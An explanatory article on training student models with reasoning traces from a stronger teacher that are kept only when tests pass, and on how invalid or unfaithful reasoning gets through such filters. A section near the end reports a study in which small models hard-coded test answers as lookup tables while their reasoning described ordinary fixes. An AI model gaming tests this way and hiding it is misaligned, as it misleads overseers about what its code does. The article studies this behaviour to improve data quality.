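# Are the reasoning steps valid in training data written by a stronger model and filtered only by tests?

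## How a stronger model's reasoning becomes training data

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities it computes from everything before it. Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they give an answer. For a programming problem, the model might restate the task, try an approach, reject it as too slow, and switch to another before giving the code.

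A model can learn this way of working from another model. In distillation, developers have a strong model, the teacher, solve many problems, and then train a second model, the student, to reproduce the teacher's traces and answers. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Because teachers make mistakes, developers often apply an outcome filter, which keeps only the examples whose final code passes a set of tests or whose final answer matches a known one. This is practical at scale because a machine can run the tests on a million programs, whereas no team can read a million traces. But the student also learns from the reasoning, which the filter does not check.

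### The recipe

Suppose the problem is to write a function that finds the longest run of equal neighbours in a list, and it comes with a dozen tests. The developer samples the teacher 16 times at a "temperature" that makes its choice of tokens partly random, which yields 16 different traces and programs. A script extracts each program and runs it on the tests. If nine programs pass every test, the developer keeps those nine with their traces and discards the other seven attempts. If no program passes every test, the developer adds nothing to the training set for that problem.

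In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) used similar settings for mathematics at Microsoft. They generated 16 attempts per problem, each at most 4,096 tokens long, checked the final answers automatically, and left problems without a correct attempt out of the training set. Their teacher almost never erred on about 40% of the problems and almost always erred on about 18%. The filter therefore also changes the mix of problems, because easy ones supply many examples and the hardest supply few or none.

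The student then trains on the stored text. Write q for the problem, c for the reasoning, y for the final output, and s for c and y joined end to end. The standard training objective, which Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, set out in their survey of the field, is to minimise

loss = − Σₜ log p(sₜ | q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

averaged over the examples. At each position t, the student incurs a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to the teacher's token shrinks. A token of reasoning counts for exactly as much as a token of code, and there are usually far more of them. A false sentence in c therefore pulls on the student as hard as a true one of the same length. Yu and colleagues write that training on long traces makes a model capture "genuine problem-solving mechanics". That may happen, but nothing in the formula secures it, since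 the loss falls whenever the student gets better at reproducing the teacher's text, sound or not.

### From STaR to DeepSeek-R1

In an early version of this method, the model wrote its own training data. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each of 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They kept the rationales whose answers matched the key. Where the model failed, they showed it the right answer and asked for a rationale leading to it. They then fine-tuned the original model on the rationales they had kept and repeated the process with the improved model until its scores levelled off. The final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size.

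Zelikman and colleagues stated their assumption that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones, and they counted it as an advantage that the method works "without needing to check new rationales' correctness". Each question had five options, so a worthless rationale followed by a blind guess would still pass the filter about one time in five.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gave the single-pass version its usual name, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled up to 100 solutions for each of a set of grade-school word problems, dropped those with wrong answers, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. A fine-tuned seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model produced about 53 correct solutions per question, but only about five distinct ones. Training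 on the distinct solutions raised that model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models of similar or somewhat larger size raised it to 49.3%.

Yuan and colleagues also dropped any solution whose written arithmetic failed when Python evaluated it. This partial check of the steps would catch 3 × 4 = 14 but pass 3 × 4 = 12 in a problem that calls for 3 + 4. Later accounts of rejection sampling, such as that of Deng and colleagues, include only the check on the final answer.

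Distillation from a much stronger teacher became a common way to build small reasoning models after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a training set of about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning examples. Of the total, 395,285 are mathematics and 211,129 are code. For each reasoning prompt, the researchers sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones. They also filtered on form, removing traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Where no mechanical rule could grade an answer, they had another model, DeepSeek-V3, compare it with a reference. Their sample prompt for that comparison mentions the reasoning process as well as the conclusion, so part of the set may have had its reasoning loosely checked too.

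DeepSeek then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on this set, with no further training. The student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, and 57.2% of those in LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on scores for its own attempts. That model's results were much lower, at 47.0% and 40.2%.

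The teacher's training had put little pressure on the truth of its steps either. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the report, that R1's precursor earned its reward for correct final answers, with no constraint on the reasoning process. R1's training kept that reward for reasoning problems and added one for staying in a single language. A trace that reached the right answer through mistaken steps therefore earned the same reward for correctness as a valid derivation.

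### How developers use it in 2026

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls DeepSeek's recipe for a reasoning model the most clearly documented, and names Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Xiaomi's MiMo as models that followed it. Public collections of machine-written traces soon appeared, and *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) lists Sky-T1, s1K, Bespoke-Stratos and OpenThoughts. By 2026 the outcome filter is a common baseline that new methods try to beat. Deng and colleagues call rejection sampling "widely adopted", and *Reflective Recovery* (2026) treats training on correct-answer traces alone as the standard form of outcome-based supervision.

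The scale has grown too. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues at NVIDIA had the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 1.2 million traces for a student with 30 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on these traces raised the student's score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics problems from 21.7% to 46.7% of the available points, and reinforcement learning then added only 1.8 points. For the 2026 olympiad, the team fine-tuned a far larger student on traces from another open model, GLM-5.2. The resulting system scored 535.4 out of 600 under contest limits on time and submissions, while the best human contestant scored 498.27.

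Published work usually uses open models as teachers, partly because closed models reveal less of their reasoning. Wang (2026) points out in *TraceForge* that some leading laboratories now return only an answer or a short summary of the reasoning, while distilling from open models remains routine.

Not every developer filters by tests. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, an earlier NVIDIA project, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) released 736,712 Python solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to 28,904 competition problems, each with its reasoning trace. They checked the format and syntax of the code, and filtered by tests only in a side experiment. Ficek and colleagues describe using tests to validate their problems and to reward reinforcement learning, but do not describe using them to filter the traces for fine-tuning. Without a test filter, the training data contains programs that fail, as well as any bad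 reasoning behind the programs that pass.

### What the filter looks at

Training data about code comes in two kinds, and "test" means something different in each. In a set like OpenCodeReasoning, the problem q is a task in plain language, the output y is a new program, and the reasoning c leads from one to the other. The check runs y on test inputs. In the other kind, q is an existing program and an input, c describes what happens when the program runs, and y is the predicted return value. The check compares y with the value from a real run. *Think Like You Execute*, an IBM paper by Thakur, Saxena and colleagues (2025), cites CodeI/O, SemCoder and rStar-Coder as earlier work that checks final outputs but not the intermediate reasoning.

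Both checks fit one rule:

keep (q, c, y) if and only if T(q, y) = 1

For new code, T(q, y) = 1 when the program y gives the expected result on every test that belongs to q. For a predicted value, T(q, y) = 1 when y equals what the program in q returns on its input. T does not depend on the reasoning c, so two examples with the same problem and output get the same verdict, even if one trace is unrelated to the problem. Deng and colleagues write their filter as corr(y) = 1, where y is the whole attempt, including the reasoning, but their verifier checks only the final answer, so the reasoning does not affect their filter either.

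Bad reasoning passes the filter more easily when the task is to predict a value from a given program than when it is to write a program. A competition program is unlikely to pass fifty tests by luck, but a predicted value may be just True or a small whole number, which faulty reasoning has a fair chance of reaching. However, someone could check the reasoning about a given program against a record of its execution. No such record exists for the choice of algorithm for a new problem.

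Correct outputs do carry some information about the reasoning, because sound reasoning succeeds more often. How much they carry is a matter of arithmetic. Let v be the share of the teacher's attempts in which every step is valid, let a be the chance that such an attempt passes, and let b be the chance that an attempt with an invalid step passes. A kept example with an invalid step is a false positive, and the share of false positives among the kept examples is

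(1 − v)b / (va + (1 − v)b)

Zelikman and colleagues in effect assume that a > b, where a is the chance that a sound trace passes the filter and b is the chance that a flawed one does. If so, filtering always lowers the share of flawed traces, but it may not lower it by much. With invented values of a = 0.95 and b = 0.3, the filter cuts the flawed share from 40% to about 17% on problems where 60% of attempts are sound, but only from 90% to about 74% on harder problems where 10% are sound. The result depends heavily on b, which can't be determined from the pass rate alone, so somebody has to examine the traces to estimate it.

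### Four properties that can come apart

A trace can be "good" in four senses, none of which guarantees another. Its output is correct if T(q, y) = 1. Its steps are valid if each is true and follows from the problem, the code and the earlier steps. The trace is causally faithful if the written steps reflect what produced the model's answer. It is useful for training if student models that learn from such traces do better on new problems.

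The Python expression sum(range(1, 5)) returns 10, because the range includes 1 but excludes 5, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10. If a model writes that the range gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, it still gets 10, because adding zero doesn't change the sum. An outcome filter keeps this example even though the step is false. The filter also discards valid reasoning when a trace lays out a sound algorithm for a new problem but the code fails because its loop stops one item early.

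Faithfulness is separate from both the validity of the steps and the correctness of the answer. A model that has seen this expression many times might answer 10 whatever working it wrote first. If it then lists 1, 2, 3 and 4 and adds them properly, the trace is valid and the answer is right, but the trace is unfaithful because the steps played no part in producing the answer. The trace with the stray zero contains a mistake, but it is faithful if the model did get its total from that list.

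A flawless trace about sum(range(1, 5)) won't improve a student that already gets all such questions right. But Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Chandra and coauthors that traces paraphrased by a language model can train a student better than manually constructed ones, even when the paraphrases contain errors.

Wang tested whether reasoning traces can be useful for training even if they did not produce the answer. He trained a model to write reasoning for answers that already existed. Two student models with the same starting point then learned from the same 5,000 prompts and the same answers by Anthropic's Fable 5, one with Fable 5's own traces and the other with traces written afterwards. The second student scored 68.3% on HumanEval+ and 59.5% on MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks, against 64.6% and 52.4% for the first. This is weak evidence that the traces written afterwards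 are better, because Wang, who offers such traces through a data service, ran each setting only once, and the first student's HumanEval+ score fell from 66.5% to 33.5% and recovered within a single training run. The results are better evidence that traces that played no part in producing the answer can train a student about as well as the teacher's own. They do not show whether the steps in either set were valid, because Wang had a judge rate how authentic the traces looked, not whether they were correct.

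### A wrong account of a correct program

Thakur and colleagues give a short example of a bad trace about a good program. Their Python function, find_peak, searches a list called arr for a peak, an element larger than its neighbours, by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. Two markers, left and right, start at the first and last positions of the list. While the markers are apart, the function sets mid to the position halfway between them, rounded down, and compares the element there with the next one. If the next one is larger, left moves to the position just after mid. Otherwise, right moves to mid. When the markers meet, the function returns that position.

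The input is [1, 3, 5, 4, 2]. Python counts positions from zero, so arr[2] is 5, the peak. The method works because a larger neighbour to the right of the middle value means the values are rising, so a peak must lie further right. Otherwise, a peak lies at the middle position or to its left. The middle column below follows the execution trace, an automatic record of the program's run, and the right-hand column follows the account a language model wrote when given the code.

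| Point in the run | The program | The model's account |
|---|---|---|
| Start | left = 0, right = 4 | left = 0, right = 4 |
| First pass, mid = 2 | Compares arr[2] = 5 with arr[3] = 4. The neighbour is smaller, so right becomes 2. | Compares arr[2] with arr[1]. Since arr[2] is larger, the peak is to the right. |
| Second pass, mid = 1 | Compares arr[1] = 3 with arr[2] = 5. The neighbour is larger, so left becomes 2. | No details, only an instruction to adjust until convergence. |
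| End | left and right are both 2. Returns 2. | No value stated. |

The account goes wrong at the first comparison. At mid = 2, it uses the left-hand neighbour, which the code does not read at that point, and it sends the search right when the program has just ruled out everything to the right of position 2. It is true that arr[2] is larger than arr[1], and the program makes that comparison one pass later, with mid = 1, so a reader who checked only the values in the list would not notice the error.

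Following the faulty account's instruction would give a wrong answer. Moving right sets left to 3, which leaves only the values 4 and 2 to search, so the program would return 3. But a model's final answer need not follow from its account. The function is called find_peak and the largest number is visible at position 2, so the model could easily end the faulty trace with "returns 2". Both examples would then have the same q and y = 2. Since T(q, 2) = 1, the filter would keep the faulty account along with the true one.

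The same thing can happen when the task is to write find_peak. The program above is correct and would pass any fair set of tests. But a teacher could write that program after wrongly explaining in its trace that the search should compare each middle element with its left-hand neighbour, when the code compares it with the right-hand one. The tests would run only the code, so the student would train on both the code and the faulty trace.

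## Filtering by tests, and what gets through

A trace with an invalid step can pass a test filter in six main ways. In four of them the program is correct, so no test of the program can reveal the invalid step. Better tests can catch only the other two, in which the program is wrong or merely contains the expected answers.

### Six ways past the filter

Suppose a straight fence is L metres long, with a post at each end and one every d metres, and L is a multiple of d. The task is to write a program that returns the number of posts. A 12-metre fence with posts 3 metres apart has four gaps and five posts, and this program is correct:

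```python
def posts(L, d):
    return L // d + 1
```

A teacher can reach the correct formula for the number of posts, L // d + 1, through two errors that cancel. Its trace might state that the fence has L // d + 1 gaps, which is one too many, and then that a fence has as many posts as gaps, when it has one more post than gaps.

The trace might instead contain a false step that the program doesn't depend on. Python's // operator rounds down, but the model could write that // rounds to the nearest whole number. Since L is a multiple of d, the division is exact and the mistake has no effect. Long traces can contain many such mistakes, because a model may make false remarks about an approach that it later drops.

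A model can also write correct code that departs from its stated plan. Say the trace proposes to count the positions 0, d, 2d and so on, stopping before L. That plan misses the last post. The model then writes a program that includes it:

```python
def posts(L, d):
    return len(range(0, L + 1, d))
```

With famous problems, the model may simply recall the solution and add reasoning as decoration. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor of two numbers appears in countless textbooks:

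```python
def gcd(a, b):
    while b:
        a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

A trace could justify this program by claiming that the remainder of a divided by b always divides both numbers. That is false, since 48 divided by 18 leaves 12, which does not divide 18. A model that had memorized the program would still write it correctly. Readers can't tell from the text alone whether the model recalled the program or worked it out and explained it badly.

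In the fifth case, the program is wrong but the tests are too weak to show it. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example from HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. The program had to return the distinct elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which does not preserve order. Reduced to its essentials, it looks like this:

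```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The program passed the original tests because Python happens to list sets such as {2, 3, 4} in increasing order. Given [6, 8, 1] twice, it returns [8, 1, 6]. A trace for this program might include the false step that converting a list to a set keeps its order. That step would cause the bug, but a filter using the original tests would keep both the step and the bug.

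Finally, the program can hard-code the expected outputs. If the teacher has seen that the tests use two particular fences, this is enough:

```python
def posts(L, d):
    return {(12, 3): 5, (20, 4): 6}[(L, d)]
```

The accompanying trace may contain a correct explanation that a fence has one more post than it has gaps. Its only error is then the claim that the program does this calculation.

### How much the filter removes

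The earlier formula for false positives applies here, with p1 (formerly a) as the pass rate of valid traces, p0 (formerly b) as that of invalid ones, and v as the share of traces that are valid before filtering:

invalid share of kept traces = (1 − v)p0 / (v p1 + (1 − v)p0)

As an invented example, suppose 70% of attempts have valid traces (v = 0.7), and the pass rate is 90% for those attempts (p1 = 0.9) and 40% for the rest (p0 = 0.4). Out of 1,000 attempts, 630 of the 700 with valid traces pass, as do 120 of the 300 with invalid traces. The developer keeps the 750 that pass, so filtering cuts the invalid share from 30% to 16%.

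The filter multiplies the ratio of invalid to valid traces by p0/p1. In the example, that factor is 4/9, so the ratio falls from 300:700 to 120:630. If the two pass rates were equal, the ratio would stay the same, however many programs the filter rejected.

The six routes show what p0 consists of. Let g be the chance that an attempt with an invalid trace still ends in a correct program, and w the chance that a wrong program from such an attempt passes, whether through weak tests or hard-coding. If the tests accept every correct program, then

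p0 = g + (1 − g)w

The invented values g = 0.25 and w = 0.2 give the p0 of 0.4 used above. Of the 300 invalid traces, 75 have correct programs, and 45 of the other 225 pass the tests with wrong programs. Perfect tests would reduce w to zero and remove those 45. If the 630 valid traces all have correct programs, the developer would then keep 705 examples, of which 75 would be invalid, or about 11%, the lowest share that improving the tests could achieve.

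| Change to the recipe | Effect on p0 |
|---|---|
| More varied test inputs, or tests aimed at likely bugs | Falls, because fewer wrong programs pass |
| Hiding the test values from the teacher | Falls if the teacher would otherwise hard-code them |
| Running the same tests again | None, if the programs behave the same way each time |
| Sampling more attempts per problem | None, because each attempt has the same chance as before |
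| Using a stronger teacher | May rise, because the teacher more often writes correct code despite a faulty explanation |
| Checking the steps as well as the program | Falls, even where the program is correct |

Sampling more attempts can slightly lower the share of training traces that are valid. The extra attempts produce some passes on hard problems that had none, and passing traces on those problems are the least likely to be valid.

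A stronger teacher should help overall, since v rises too, but the filter then contributes less. With invented values of v = 0.9, p1 = 0.98 and p0 = 0.8, the invalid share falls only from 10% to about 8%. Tests that wrongly reject correct programs lower p1 and p0 together, so the developer loses data without much change in the ratio between them.

### Wrong programs that pass

Researchers have measured how weak tests are, mostly to correct benchmark scores. Their results are relevant to w, although none of these researchers counted invalid reasoning.

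HumanEval originally had about ten tests per task. Liu and colleagues raised the average to 764 with a system called EvalPlus. ChatGPT wrote some difficult inputs, and a program made many more by changing these slightly, such as by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The expected output came from a reference solution. Across 26 models, the largest drop in the share of tasks solved was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Some of HumanEval's own reference solutions were also wrong.

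Platforms that run programming contests generally keep their tests private, so developers who build training sets from contest problems have to make their own. In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the generated tests in CodeContests, a widely used training set, and found that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million inputs obeyed the rules of their problems. For instance, a problem may specify a graph without cycles, but a generated input may contain a cycle. A correct program can crash on such an input or return a meaningless answer.

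The team then checked each problem's tests against contest submissions already labelled correct or incorrect, 1.72 million in total. On more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions. A filter based on those tests would keep very few solutions to these problems, however good the teacher model was.

The opposite error, passing a wrong program, is the one that raises w. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured it in *CodeHacker* on 2,000 contest problems, after removing inputs that broke the rules. On the half of the problems where simply comparing outputs is enough to judge a program, about 24% of the known wrong programs passed the CodeContests tests. About 16% passed the tests of TACO, another training set, and about 14% passed those of CodeContests+, which Wang and colleagues built as a replacement.

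Shi and colleagues then had a language model analyze individual wrong programs and write inputs to make them fail, which brought the figure below 4%. That gain may be smaller for wrong programs the model has not analyzed. The tests in *AetherCode* (2025), a contest benchmark, reject every wrong solution its makers collected, but they may miss others.

These percentages are calculated out of wrong programs only, and a good teacher writes few of them. When Shi and colleagues applied their stricter tests to programs by current models, the share of problems that DeepSeek V3.2 solved fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, so only about 2% of its accepted programs were wrong. For Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, the share fell from 51.0% to 47.5%, so about 7% of its accepted programs were wrong. On contest problems with a strong teacher, wrong programs that pass weak tests probably make up only a few percent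 of the kept examples. If invalid traces are much more common than that, most of them must come with correct programs.

Small test suites miss more wrong programs. *OJBench* (2025), another contest benchmark, found that every model's score fell as the number of tests grew. *Codehacks* (2025) cites an earlier check of 541,552 accepted solutions to 939 problems from the contest site AtCoder, in which extra random tests exposed wrongly accepted programs on 43.1% of the problems. That figure is a share of problems, not solutions, and a problem counts towards it even if only one accepted solution among hundreds is wrong.

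In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repaired the CodeContests dataset by generating 430,215 new correctness tests for the original problems and cutting the collection from 12,275 problems to 2,723. They dropped problems for several reasons, including too few correct solutions and too many wrong ones that had passed.

Larger software projects seem to have a bigger gap. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads the issue and changes the code, and the change, called a patch, counts as a fix if it passes the project's tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. They used GPT-5 to write new tests for the code each fix affects, then to create faulty versions of the official fix that still passed and write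 tests that reject them. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One issue was in Django, a framework for building websites. The fix had to pass a database password to another program in a form that allows only text. The project's test used a text password, so 25 patches passed although they would fail on a password stored as a number. Two of the researchers classified 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

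Some of the rejected patches may be correct. The team found that its new tests were too closely tied to the official fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests. Excluding those tasks leaves 1,683 rejections, about 15% of the same total. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in their review of such audits, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only reduce the number accepted, whether or not the newly rejected patches are faulty.

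An earlier audit shows how hard it can be to judge a patch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 passing patches from three systems. According to Wu and colleagues' account of the audit, 68 failed when the auditors ran all of the project's tests, and 260 behaved differently from the official fix on generated inputs. The auditors inspected 77 of those 260 by hand, judging 22 wrong and 4 correct. They left the other 51 undecided, which often indicates that the issue doesn't specify what the program should do.

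Tests written by a model are weaker still. Wu and colleagues report that 50 of the 229 Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed model-written tests failed the benchmark's withheld tests, as did 58 of the 176 from GPT-4o. After the models revised their patches using the results of the model-written tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the withheld tests rose from 21.8% to 25.5% for Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% for GPT-4o. A developer who lets the teacher retry against the tests later used as the filter risks the same effect.

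### Dual Agreement

When a language model has also invented the problem, there may be no trusted solution or test. This is the case in Thakur and colleagues' pipeline at IBM, where one model writes the problems, the candidate programs and the tests. They filter with Dual Agreement, which they adapted from an earlier method. It relies on the idea that many programs and many tests are unlikely to agree with each other if they are all wrong.

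The pipeline runs each of five candidate programs on each of 25 candidate tests and records the 125 results. It then groups programs that pass and fail exactly the same tests into clusters, and gives each cluster C a score:

score(C) = number of programs in C × number of tests they all pass

The example task is to compute a greatest common divisor. Four of the five programs behave identically and pass 18 tests, so their cluster scores 4 × 18 = 72. The fifth program passes five tests and scores 1 × 5 = 5. The pipeline selects the higher-scoring cluster and keeps its shortest, most readable program. Failing the other seven tests does not necessarily mean the four programs are wrong, because a model wrote the expected values and may have got some wrong.

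Thakur and colleagues checked the score on 5,000 problems with known solutions. Only 6.1% of the selected programs were correct when the best cluster scored below 15, compared with 96.9% when it scored above 60. With five programs and 25 tests, a score above 60 requires at least three programs that agree, because two can reach only 50. The score is therefore a good guide at the extremes, provided that the developer discards low-scoring problems instead of always taking the best cluster. On a separate set of 500 problems, the selected program matched the known solution 84.9% of the time.

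*X-Coder* (2026) describes a simpler vote. Eight programs written by a DeepSeek-R1 model each produce an output for a test input, and the most common output becomes the expected answer. On problems with verified tests, that answer was wrong 5.27% of the time.

In both methods, programs that agree may all be wrong in the same way, a weakness Thakur and colleagues acknowledge. If four programs are based on the same misreading of the task and pass 15 tests that contain it too, they score 60. A lone correct program would fail those 15 tests and pass at most the other 10, so it would score at most 10 and lose. The risk is greater when the programs are not independent, and IBM's published prompt asks the model for all five in a single reply.

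Even a perfect score validates only the program, not the reasoning that accompanies it. The score of 72 depends only on what the four programs return, so it would be the same if each came with the false claim about remainders from the earlier example. Thakur and colleagues therefore use Dual Agreement to choose programs, and they check the reasoning in a separate step.

### Lookup tables behind ordinary debugging

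Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, produced hard-coding with an innocent explanation in small models, Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters. Each model received a faulty contest program and a set of tests, wrote its reasoning, and returned a corrected program. The training used reinforcement learning rather than distillation, but the reward worked like an outcome filter because it depended on passing the same tests the model had been shown.

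The 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all of the visible tests, but its pass rate on hidden tests for the same problems levelled off at about 32%. Over the same period, a growing share of its programs were lookup tables, which compare the input with each visible test and return the stored answer. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reasoning almost never mentioned the table. Jia and colleagues found this by searching the reasoning for lookup code, and an LLM judge that assessed its meaning gave similar results. The larger model showed the same pattern.

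In one of their examples, the program must decide whether a small grid of symbols occurs inside a larger one. The faulty version reads the wrong rows and stops its loops too early. The prompt contains eight visible tests and an instruction not to hard-code them. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly criticizes the code for not handling empty or badly formed input, and recommends sliding the small grid across the large one to compare them. The program it then returns instead checks the input against each of the eight tests, returning "Yes" if it matches the first, "No" if it matches the second, and so on.

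The researchers also tried a variant of training in which only the positions in the reasoning text directly contributed to the parameter updates. The model then disclosed the lookup table in its reasoning far more often, but it kept writing lookup tables and did no better on the hidden tests. A filter based on the visible tests would keep both the traces that disclose the table and the misleading ones, and a student model would learn to hard-code from both.

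These results come from small models in a setting that made cheating easy, so they do not show how often a strong teacher would do the same. Hidden tests are a well-known remedy for this kind of cheating. Chambon and colleagues describe rewarding programs for passing them as the established practice in reinforcement learning for code, and a distillation filter can use them in the same way. A table of eight stored answers fails when a hidden test uses a ninth input. But a correct program passes hidden tests even if its trace describes a different program. To find out how common such traces are, someone has to read a sample of what the filter kept.

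## Showing the teacher the answer when it fails

Outcome filtering leaves out problems the teacher never solves. To include them, many developers put the correct answer in the teacher's prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it. The trace usually ends with the correct answer, so the filter keeps it. Traces written this way are called answer-conditioned, and those written without seeing the answer are called answer-blind.

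Suppose the question is how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and six numbers, such as 15 and 30, are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. A model that doesn't subtract the overlap answers 53 and fails the filter. If the developer then shows it the answer, the model might correctly subtract the six numbers it counted twice. But it might instead write that it must subtract six because 1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 11 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5, which is not a valid reason. The filter would accept either trace because both end in 47.

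### From STaR to current pipelines

Showing a model the answer after it fails goes back to STaR, where Zelikman and colleagues called it rationalization. The developer adds the correct answer as a hint to a question the model got wrong, keeps the new rationale if it ends in that answer, and removes the hint before training. The model therefore learns to write, from the question alone, rationales that it first wrote after seeing the answer.

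The hint makes the filter much easier to pass. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a version of STaR with Qwen3-8B on 4,000 questions from MuSiQue, where each answer requires combining facts from several supplied paragraphs. The model got 1,466 right without help. The team then retried 2,529 of the failed questions with the hint, and 2,205 (87%) of the new rationales passed. The model is unlikely to have reasoned soundly that often on questions it had just failed. The hint probably raises p0, the pass rate of traces with invalid steps, so the filter does less to increase the share of valid traces. Some of the accepted rationales referred to the provided answer, although the training prompt no longer contained it.

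Some recent pipelines show the teacher the answer every time, not only after a failure. In *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained students to predict which functions call which others when a program runs. They gave the teacher, GPT-5.4, each of 8,454 programs with its recorded calls and asked it to explain how to work them out. Training on these explanations raised a 32-billion-parameter student's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly predicted calls, from 46.6% to 71.2%.

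Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, gave GPT-5-mini 2,674 chemistry questions with their answers and asked for a short summary of the reasoning steps. Three of the four students trained on this data kept producing complete reasoning traces, but Olmo-3-7B did so on only 22% of a set of grade-school math problems. Neither team trained a comparison student on traces written without access to the answer, so we can't tell from either result whether including the answer in the prompt helped or hurt.

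### The same problems with and without the answer

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. They had Qwen3-8B write two traces per mathematics problem under each of two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other added the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. Under each prompt, they kept the first trace with a correct final answer. They used only the 935 problems that had a correct trace under both prompts, so the two training sets had the same problems and the same number of examples. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B with the same recipe, one on each set.

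| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva, university-level science and mathematics | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, harder competition mathematics | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+, short Python tasks | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| HumanEval+, short Python tasks | 72.8% | 63.6% |
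| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice science | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice general knowledge | 54.8% | 54.0% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500 before any of this training. Training on the answer-blind traces left that score unchanged, while training on the answer-conditioned ones lowered it by about 16 points, with a loss between 15.6 and 16.6 points in every run. The loss was larger on harder problems. Both students scored 95.3% on the easiest of the five levels, but on the hardest the answer-blind student scored 89.8% and the answer-conditioned student scored 70.9%.

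Part of the loss came from problems the student never finished. Compared with 0.4% for the other student, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces gave no usable answer within its 32,768-token limit on 7.4% of the MATH-500 problems. But it also scored 9.5 points lower on the problems both students finished.

The answer-conditioned traces were shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters compared with 24,700 for the answer-blind traces, yet the student that learned from them wrote longer traces when tested. Lee and colleagues' explanation is that a model that already has the answer doesn't need to search for it, so the student gets little practice at searching from its traces. To check whether length itself was the problem, they cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another student, which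 scored 95.0%.

For the two Python benchmarks, Lee and colleagues ran a separate version of the experiment in which the "answer" was a reference program. Qwen3-8B solved 474 problems from the MBPP training set, once with the reference program and once without it. They kept the 379 problems for which both solutions passed every test. A test filter would therefore have accepted every example in both sets, but the scores of the students trained on them differed by more than nine points.

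The code result is less certain than the mathematics result. The gap on MBPP+ ranged from 5.3 to 11.9 points across the three runs, and the gap on HumanEval+ was only 1.6 times its standard error. Trace length did not cause the gap here either. In two runs with shortened answer-blind traces, the student averaged 70.7% on MBPP+, compared with 59.2% for answer-conditioned traces.

### Reasoning towards the answer

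Lee and colleagues looked for a visible difference between the two sets of traces and found one in the position of the answer. For a trace c, let pos(c) be the point at which the correct answer first appears in the reasoning, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The answer-first rate of a set of traces is

answer-first rate = (number of traces with pos(c) < 0.2) / (number of traces)

In mathematics, 47.4% of the answer-conditioned traces and 26.6% of the answer-blind ones counted as answer-first. An answer-blind trace can count as answer-first if, for example, the model solves an easy problem at once and spends the rest of the trace checking. In code, fragments copied word for word from the reference program appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 13.0% of the answer-conditioned traces and 1.3% of the answer-blind ones.

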